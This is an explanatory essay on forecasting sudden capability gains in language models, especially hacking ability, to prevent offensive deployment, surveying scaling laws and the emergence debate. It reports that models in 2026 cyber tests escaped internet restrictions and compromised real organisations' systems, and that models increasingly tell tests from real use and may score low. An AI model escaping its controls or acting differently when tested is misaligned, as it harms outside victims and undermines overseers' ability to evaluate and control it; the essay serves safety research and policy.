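# Forecasting sudden capability gains in language models to prevent offensive deployment: benefits, limits and risks

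## The argument for forecasting and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude now write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of their abilities are dangerous if misused, and the best-documented example is breaking into computer networks. Sometimes a new model is much better at such a task than anyone expected from earlier models. Forecasting sudden capability gains means estimating in advance when a model will acquire a given ability or how strong that ability will be. Advocates hope that such forecasts would give developers and governments time to prevent dangerous models from being used in attacks.

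The main reason to forecast sudden capability gains is to gain time. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that after a sudden jump a model may pose a threat before anyone has had the chance to prepare for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. A good forecast would give them some of the missing evidence sooner.

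### How a model gets its abilities

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it predicts what follows a passage of text. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, to autocomplete. The model takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next word would get a higher probability in similar contexts. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. During this stage, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can test each one.

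Pretraining produces a model that only continues text. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on examples of good work and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as correct code. They may then connect it to a web browser, a memory and other tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The resulting system is usually called an agent.

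Two quantities describe a pretraining run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on it. GPT-3, by Bowman's account, took roughly 20,000 times as much as the original GPT, with hardly any change of design, and the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. For a text of N words it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

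where p is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word after seeing the words before it. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

Loss falls predictably as compute grows. The relationship fits a formula called a scaling law, L = (k/C)ᵃ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. If a were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the formula is a straight line, which developers can extend to predict the loss of larger runs before training. OpenAI predicted an overall measure of GPT-4's performance in this way, from small models that together used about 0.1 per cent of the final model's resources.

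### Why developers find abilities by testing

This precision does not extend to particular skills. A model may or may not learn to add numbers or find a flaw in a program as a by-product of training, and developers find out by testing the finished model. They often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, to compare models.

Three-digit addition became the standard illustration of a sudden capability gain. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes, measured in parameters (also called weights). Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. The full model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, so the figures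 don't show how steeply scores rose between the two. But anyone who had tested only the small models would have had little reason to expect the large one to be able to add.

A model can gain a skill suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly, because a single skill may affect only a tiny share of the text. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on one day. Suppose that one word in a million in the training text is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that guesses blindly among a thousand possible answers has a loss of about 6.9 on each of those words, and a model that can add has a loss near zero. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by only about 0.000007, which is too small to notice.

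A dangerous skill can emerge in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and found it a step up from earlier models in hacking ability. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

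Testing also has limits, because a score depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, extra computing time and further training that bring out what a model can do. Bowman notes that researchers discovered only several months after GPT-3's broad release that it could solve harder problems when asked to write out its reasoning. CSET concludes that a test can show that a model has an ability but can rarely show that it lacks one. Some tests are also slow. Researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a model with a dangerous ability may still score low.

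For these reasons, "capability" has to mean what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. A forecast that a model will "be able to hack" means little unless the forecaster specifies the model's tools, its computing time and the defences it faces.

### What offensive deployment means

Offensive deployment means releasing, leaking or using a model in a way that helps carry out an attack. "Offensive" has its military sense here and does not refer to insulting or hateful output. That is a separate problem, which Ganguli and colleagues also measured and which grew smoothly with model size in their tests. Offensive deployment can happen by four routes, and a forecast does not apply to all of them in the same way.

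The most familiar is access. A developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model over the internet, and some of those customers are attackers. AI companies' own security analyses, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Restricting who can use a model reduces this risk but does not remove it. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* recounts that within weeks the company was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had gained access through a system meant for its outside vendors. The report did not concern an attack, but it shows how unauthorised users could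 reach a model despite a restricted release.

Attackers may also have the model's weights, because they stole them or because the developer published them. They can then run the model on their own machines, strip out its safeguards and train it further, and the developer can no longer monitor them or cut them off. Publication is hard to undo, so a warning is far more useful before publication than after it. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, a partial substitute for theft, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and can spread advanced abilities even when the weights stay secret.

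A third possibility is that the attacker is the model's rightful holder. A state or developer may use a model in its own offensive operations without releasing it. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since the public knows little about the models that companies run only internally. This case is a problem for the forecasting argument because a holder who wants the capability has no reason to treat a forecast of it as a warning, and may use the forecast to plan its operations.

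Finally, an agent may attack a target that nobody told it to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during tests of hacking ability in 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Defense One (2026) reports that the Claude models had been given internet access by mistake and that the three cases came from 141,006 test runs. The rate was very low, but the harm occurred during testing. A developer who hopes to prevent such harm therefore needs the forecast before the first serious test, which may come well before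 any decision about release.

### How the argument began

Researchers called for forecasts of capability gains before the models that now make them urgent existed. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) included "emergent hazardous capabilities" in a list of research problems. They observed that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without being explicitly taught it, and that users of an image system had found, after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures. They reasoned that if designers do not know what their models can do, it will be difficult to deploy them safely. They asked for tools to "better foresee unexpected jumps in capabilities", and suggested a growing set of tests for hazardous abilities, methods for reading a model's abilities from its weights alone, and the extrapolation of future abilities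 from present ones. They also wanted researchers to plant hidden abilities in models to check whether the detection methods would find them.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that if someone could adapt a leading model for hacking, the skill needed to become a hacker might fall sharply. They also warned that some systems might be "unsuitable for proliferation" and would have to run on secure machines. Together, this passage and the previous one contain most of the present argument.

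A few months later, Ganguli and colleagues, then at Anthropic, argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities, and that this combination is a hazard. Predictability attracts investment because a developer can work out in advance what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be, but nobody can predict which specific abilities it will have. Bowman later called this "buying a mystery box". Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They wanted a systematic study of how often jumps happen, on what kinds of task and why, and whether any leading indicators precede them. Their paper also suggests an objection to forecasting, because if predictable returns encourage companies to build larger models, better predictions of specific abilities might encourage them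 further.

Neither paper offered a working method for forecasting. Four years later, Bengio and colleagues still wrote that researchers could not reliably predict when specific capabilities would emerge, and that experts disagreed about how unpredictable the sudden gains were.

### The five premises

In this argument, a forecast is a statement made in advance about when a capability will arrive or how strong it will be, with a probability or a range. It needs a probability because training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can produce one model that solves a task reliably and another that fails at it, according to work that *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites and extends. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which forecasters should also count their false alarms on models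 that never gain the ability and test the finished method on cases they have not seen. Without these checks, an indicator is "weather lore, not weather forecasting". Counting false alarms matters because a forecaster who predicts danger every month will never miss a dangerous model, but people will soon stop listening.

The interval between a usable forecast and the arrival of the capability is the lead time. With these terms the argument runs as follows.

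1. Some dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, in the sense that the rise is much larger than earlier models or the trend so far led observers to expect.
2. Forecasters can predict their arrival accurately, and early enough for a response.
3. The developers, governments and defenders who receive the forecast can act on it, and will.
4. Their action reduces offensive use.
5. The forecast does not help rival developers and attackers more than it helps defenders.

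Each of the five premises sounds reasonable alone, but all five are much less likely to hold together. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five only about 33 per cent. That figure slightly understates the case for forecasting, because a premise can fail without defeating the argument. If dangerous capabilities arrive gradually, forecasting is less urgent, but it is also easier and could still give people time to prepare. But if forecasts help attackers more than defenders, accurate forecasting does net harm, and greater accuracy may well increase that harm.

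"Early enough" depends on what the recipient has to do. A month's warning may be plenty for a developer who only needs to postpone a release, but nearly useless to a hospital that has to replace old software. So the same forecast can satisfy the second premise for one recipient but not for another.

The claim that gains are sudden is also in tension with the claim that forecasters can see them coming, because the gains that are easiest to forecast follow a trend and so would not be called sudden. Both claims can be true only if the capability jumps on the measure people were watching, but something else they could have measured changes beforehand and makes a forecast possible. That earlier signal might be partial progress on the task, the behaviour of a smaller model after extra training, or a change inside the network.

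## What counts as a sudden gain

The first premise, that some dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, is hard to test as stated because researchers use "sudden" for four different comparisons. They compare models of different sizes, checkpoints from one training run, successive releases, or a single model before and after someone finds a better way to use it. Most of the academic dispute is about model size, but the capabilities available to attackers depend more on releases and on better ways of using the released models.

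### Four kinds of jump

The GPT-3 addition scores show a jump across model sizes, in which a large model can do something that smaller models trained in the same way cannot. The jump doesn't have to happen quickly in time, because the developer can train all the sizes at once.

A jump can also happen within one training run, when one checkpoint fails at a task and a slightly later one succeeds. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) documents such jumps in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. In one variant of the training, the model's handling of phrases improved in clear steps while its loss on new text fell gradually. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) argues that a model goes through many abrupt changes at different times, and that averaging the loss over all the text blurs them into a smooth curve. By following the loss on individual examples,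 the researchers could pick out separate jumps.

Governments and the public mostly see jumps between releases. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 16 for the next best model. That is a moderate improvement, but Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Successive releases may differ in size, data and training methods at once, so it is hard to tell from the jump alone what caused it. How large the jump looks also depends on the observer, because a developer can test the checkpoints between two releases and outsiders usually can't. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so the estimate of what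 the model could do changed considerably without a new model release.

The fourth kind of jump comes from better elicitation of an unchanged model. Long addition is again the standard example. Bengio and colleagues note that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Writing out the steps lets a model add one column at a time instead of working out all the carrying before it writes the first digit. Bengio and colleagues call this an "emergent capability", a term other researchers use for jumps across model sizes, and this double use has confused the debate.

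The effect of an elicitation technique can also depend on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which a technique was useless or harmful for small models and helped only large ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training a model to write down intermediate results improved eight-digit addition only in models with at least 40 million parameters. A tester who tried either technique on a small model would have dismissed it and then underestimated what larger models could do.

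Some elicitation gains are gradual. An agent can do better when its user pays for more computing time, which lets it write more, try more approaches and correct more mistakes. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in computing time improved performance on simulated attacks by roughly the same amount, with no observed plateau. The Decoder reports that in a later set of AISI tests, newer models benefited more from extra computing time than older ones. A test that gives every model the same small computing budget will therefore tend to understate the newest models' capabilities the most.

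### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

The usual name for jumps across model sizes, emergence, comes from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach some critical scale, then rise well above chance. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and models in Google's LaMDA family scored near zero until about 10²³, roughly five times as much. Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower the critical scale, and they do not treat it as a fixed property of the ability.

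Another of their cases shows that a flat score can mislead. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much training compute.

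CSET points out that the definition does not mention suddenness or unpredictability, although both are essential to Wei and colleagues' claim. Taken literally, it would cover an ability that grew slowly and steadily with model size.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss of (N/c)^α on each token, the unit of text that it predicts (a digit, say), where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Its probability of getting one token right is then

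p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If the answer has K tokens and the scorer gives a mark only when all of them are right, the expected score is about p^K. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The models are the same in both cases, and only the harsher score makes the improvement look abrupt.

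Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect with a single answer. The scorer gives a full mark if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and no mark otherwise. A model whose probability for the right option rises from 24 to 26 per cent may go from no mark to a full mark on that question.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. They also gave the models many more questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance. A test with 100 questions is too small to detect a success rate of one in a thousand. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of the reported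 cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

Some results will also look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations. A researcher who searches these for striking graphs will find some.

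These results show that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump inside the model, but not that jumps never happen, which Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly deny claiming. Some readers concluded more than the paper supports. According to CSET, the US House science committee described the work on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would rise. CSET adds that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their finer scores for jumps that others had already discovered. Whether finer scores can predict a jump in advance is a separate, harder question.

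### Why the harsh score may be the one that matters

For some purposes, partial credit is worth little. CSET observes that a model that nearly completes a task has little more practical value than one that fails completely. An attack that depends on a long chain of actions, for example, fails if the intruder cannot get past an early step.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with the same probability p, failures are independent, and a single failure ends the attack. The whole attack then succeeds with probability p³². The last column of the table gives the chance that a tester who runs the attack ten times sees no success.

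| Success per step | Success of the whole attack | Chance of no success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | less than 0.01% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 per cent turns an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. A tester who gave the first model only ten attempts would probably see ten failures and might report that it cannot carry out the attack. The danger can therefore rise suddenly even when the underlying skill rises smoothly. The objection by Schaeffer and colleagues does not make the danger any less sudden, but it does give forecasters a skill to measure in the meantime, which is success per step.

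The calculation depends on assumptions that real attacks break, such as that all steps are equally hard. If a model always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at the remaining one 3 per cent of the time, its average success rate per step is about 97 per cent. The formula would predict that 37 per cent of attacks succeed, but the true figure is 3 per cent. If a later model masters that one step, attacks will go from rarely succeeding to always succeeding. The average per step will rise by only about 3 percentage points, so a forecaster who follows only the average would miss the change.

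The other main assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is untrue even for the digits of a sum. In an attack, failures may cluster on the networks that a model handles badly. Suppose that a model succeeds at every step on half of the networks and at 80 per cent of steps on the other half. Its average is 90 per cent, as in the first row of the table, but it completes about half of its attacks instead of the 3 per cent expected under independence.

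The model may also recover from mistakes. If it can try each step twice, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, a success rate of 90 per cent per try becomes 99 per cent per step. The whole attack then succeeds 72.5 per cent of the time, with no change in the model. This is one reason extra computing time can matter so much. Consistent with this, The Decoder reports that extra time helped most in AISI's tests where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeded. Against a defended network, though, a failed try may alert someone. AISI's simulated networks carried no penalty for setting off alarms, so tests on them may overstate how much retrying would help a real attacker.

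All-or-nothing scoring is also less appropriate when a person works with the model. A skilled attacker can take over where the model gets stuck, and an intrusion that stops halfway may already have exposed valuable data. The average number of completed steps is probably a better measure for these uses, and it rises more gradually. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore most appropriate when the model carries out an attack alone or helps people who could not do the hard steps themselves.

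### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

Scoring does not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some that remained under a smooth score. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

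On eight of the tasks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues also scored the two sets of exam questions with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option, and found the same turning point. They therefore propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

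Du and colleagues also measured the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities that a model gives to the options and the correct values, so that lower is better. The score was already falling before the loss reached 2.2. This could support Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used the same measure to make jumps by LaMDA models disappear, but Du and colleagues answer that a lower Brier score does not always mean better performance. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random choice scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each option a quarter scores 0.75, although neither knows the answer. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore partly reflect a model that is learning to be less confident, which makes the LaMDA result weaker evidence of gradually growing ability.

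Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss had passed the threshold. A gradual rise can be just as hard to forecast. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to guessing on those four tasks. Someone who had only those 28 models could not have told from the scores when, or whether, performance would improve.

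A similar pattern appears in much smaller networks. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tracked the ability to recall and continue number sequences seen earlier in the input. Larger networks acquired this ability after fewer training examples, but networks of all sizes acquired it at about the same loss, except for the smallest network on one measure.

Some jumps may result from the structure of the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a task that needs several operations in sequence may require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that requires following a chain of references, and networks below a minimum depth cannot solve it. The paper offers this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It is a good counterexample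 to the claim that all jumps are products of scoring, but the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that hacking ability depends on depth in this way.

Consistent with this evidence, a more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), argues that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, while others appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in a model's internal workings. Researchers still cannot say which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

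### The part that chance plays

Most graphs of ability against size show only one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. They therefore don't show how much models of the same size vary. Zhao, Qin and colleagues examined this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data.

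At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As size increased, the share of successful networks and their average score rose gradually, but the most common result flipped abruptly from failure to success. On a related counting task, performance jumped suddenly with size for one seed and rose steadily for another. The two groups remained visible under a continuous score, so they were not an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring.

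There was also a real threshold. Successful networks first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers, or at two attention heads (units of width). Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

Suppose that 20 per cent of training runs gain an ability at one model size and 60 per cent at the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 48 per cent chance of seeing the smaller fail and the larger succeed, and may wrongly conclude that the ability requires the larger size. There is also an 8 per cent chance of the reverse, which would look like a loss of ability.

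It is less clear how far this applies to the largest models. Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources to train those repeatedly, so they reset parts of two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained each again from 80 random starts. With exam questions making up 10 per cent of the new training text, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the level of guessing. The runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not split, and nearly all scored at about the level of guessing or higher. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a failure to follow a format is less interesting than an inability to plan an attack. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any forecast that names an exact size at which a skill will appear.

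### Which jumps a forecaster could hope to predict

Bengio and colleagues accept that the leaps happen. They describe experts as disagreeing about how unpredictable the leaps are and whether new methods will make them easier to forecast, a narrower dispute than the argument about mirages might suggest.

This evidence supports the first premise, though in a weaker form than early accounts of emergence implied. Many jumps across model sizes are abrupt only in the score that researchers chose. That score may still be the right one for attacks that succeed or fail as a whole, in which case the danger rises suddenly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. These jumps are the most promising to forecast because forecasters can track success on individual steps, provided someone has identified the hard steps beforehand.

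Loss thresholds allow more limited forecasts. A developer can use a scaling law to predict roughly when a model's loss will reach 2.2, but can learn that 2.2 is the threshold only from a model that has already passed it. The threshold may also change with the training text or model design, both of which Du and colleagues kept fixed. Where the outcome depends on the random seed, even the best possible forecast would only be a probability. Developers can catch a jump within a single run by testing checkpoints often, although this is closer to early detection than to forecasting.

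Jumps between releases reflect all of these causes, as well as a company's decisions about what to train and when to publish it. Outsiders can only extrapolate from earlier releases, so they may be surprised by something the developer has known for months.

Evaluators can forecast some elicitation gains by measuring how a model improves with computing time and extending the curve to budgets too large to test, at least while the relationship stays regular. New elicitation techniques are much harder to foresee because no change in the model precedes them. They may also come after release, when attackers already have access to the model and nobody can withdraw the weights if the developer has published them. Forecasters can at most allow a margin for undiscovered techniques, and step-by-step prompting suggests that the margin would sometimes have to be large.

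## Predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones

A forecast made before training gives the developer the most time to act. The developer can still change the training data, prepare safeguards or decide not to train the model. But the only evidence at that stage comes from smaller or older models, and those models may all fail at the abilities that matter most.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

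Scaling laws predict a model's loss, whereas a government worried about hacking wants to know how well the model will do at a task. The usual solution has two steps. The first is the scaling law for loss, with one term added:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

C is again training compute, A and α are constants fitted to small models, and the new term, E, is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since no model can predict text perfectly. In the second step, forecasters fit an S-shaped curve that relates loss to the task score:

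S = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

S is the score, b is the score from guessing, and a is the most the score can rise above b. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and its maximum, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Forecasters put the planned compute into the first formula, then put the resulting loss into the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. In the first step, Meta predicted the loss on the right answers to test questions instead of on general text.

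Errors in the first step grow in the second. Suppose that b is 0, a is 1, k is 10 and L₀ is 2.0. If the first formula predicts a loss of 2.00 and the true loss is 2.05, an error of about 2.5 per cent, the forecast score is 50 per cent, which is 12 percentage points above the real score of 38 per cent.

The second step can also go wrong because small models usually lie on the flat lower part of the S. In the example, a model with a loss of 2.5 scores 0.7 per cent and a model with a loss of 2.3 scores 4.7 per cent. A different curve, with a ceiling of 50 per cent and a midpoint of 2.07, gives 0.7 and 4.6 per cent for the same two models. With such data, a forecaster could hardly tell the two curves apart, but for a large model with a loss of 1.8, the first curve gives a score of 88 per cent and the second gives 47 per cent.

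### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early attempt. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate, though OpenAI made it shortly after GPT-4's training began and without using partial results.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It skipped the loss step and fitted a formula directly to the success rates:

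−(average of log p) = A × C^(−α)

where p is the probability of solving a problem in one attempt. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

The 15 missing problems matter more for safety than the successes. The small models solved them too rarely for anyone to estimate a success rate, so OpenAI had no rates to extrapolate from. Its forecast therefore covered only skills that small models already had to some degree. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a reasoning test on which its earlier models had got worse as they grew, a trend that GPT-4 reversed.

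### How often task scores follow a trend

The most thorough recent test of direct forecasting is by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and measured them on twelve popular benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted −log Q = A × C^(−α), where Q is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit, with an average error of 2 percentage points. In a comparison of methods, the average relative error was 2.0 per cent for the direct fit and 6.4 per cent for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve.

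On one set of science questions, the two-step curve fitted the small models better than a flexible direct curve did, but predicted the large ones less accurately. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will hold. The direct method was less accurate on harder tasks, with a relative error of 9.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.4 per cent on one of the two programming benchmarks.

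Krajewski and colleagues also predicted the chance that a model solves a programming problem at least once in several attempts, with a relative error of about 8 per cent on the runs they had held back. This measure is closer to the position of an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other tasks, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or had no trend.

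They also found that small changes in method could create or destroy a trend. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, even though the two studies trained models on some of the same text. The second study offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, appeared to have no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was clearer in a study with a wider range of models.

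The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used a single training recipe and excluded from their fits any model that scored less than 5 percentage points above guessing. They found that forecasts became fragile below a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. They showed that forecasters can extend a trend once it has begun, whereas Lourie and colleagues asked how often a usable trend exists. Someone worried about a dangerous ability has to forecast that ability, and cannot switch to a task with a smoother curve. The 39 per cent figure from Lourie and colleagues is therefore more relevant to safety, although it comes from ordinary benchmarks and from only one of the two studies they examined.

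Some irregular trends may result from poor choices of the settings that developers fix before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated a scaling law for loss from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to obtain an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

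A developer who tunes small models badly will underestimate their abilities. Large models are easier to tune, so the developer may mistake the effect of better tuning for a jump in ability. But better tuning improves only the forecast of loss, and the largest model in the study had just 268 million parameters. Even with good tuning, small errors grew when the researchers extended the curve.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

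Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, on which performance is hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's score is calculated from its predictions, question by question, for five families of models.

The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer among everything it could write next. On a set of school science questions, this probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of the questions. The scorer then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. After this step, only about 40 per cent of the questions showed such a strong correlation. Giving a mark only when the right option has the highest probability weakened the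 relationship further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent and the most tempting wrong answer 0.8 per cent, with the rest spread over text that is not among the options. The model is marked correct. A larger model gives them 3 and 4 per cent. The probability of the right answer has tripled, as a forecaster might have predicted from a scaling law, but the model now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Schaeffer and colleagues think that this may be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to change together as compute grows. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore predictability,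 because it also depends on the wrong options.

This weakness affects tests of dangerous knowledge, which are often multiple-choice. It matters less for hacking tasks, where the model has to produce something that works and there is no list of plausible wrong answers.

### Measuring very small success rates

The simplest way to measure small models' ability on a task they seem unable to do is to let them try many more times. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models attempt each problem until they succeeded once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. On many tasks where small models normally score zero, they succeeded around once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size.

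Hu and colleagues derived a formula for the rise that resembles the one Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used for a single token. For a model with N parameters, the probability of producing the whole answer is

p = exp(−c × N^(−α))

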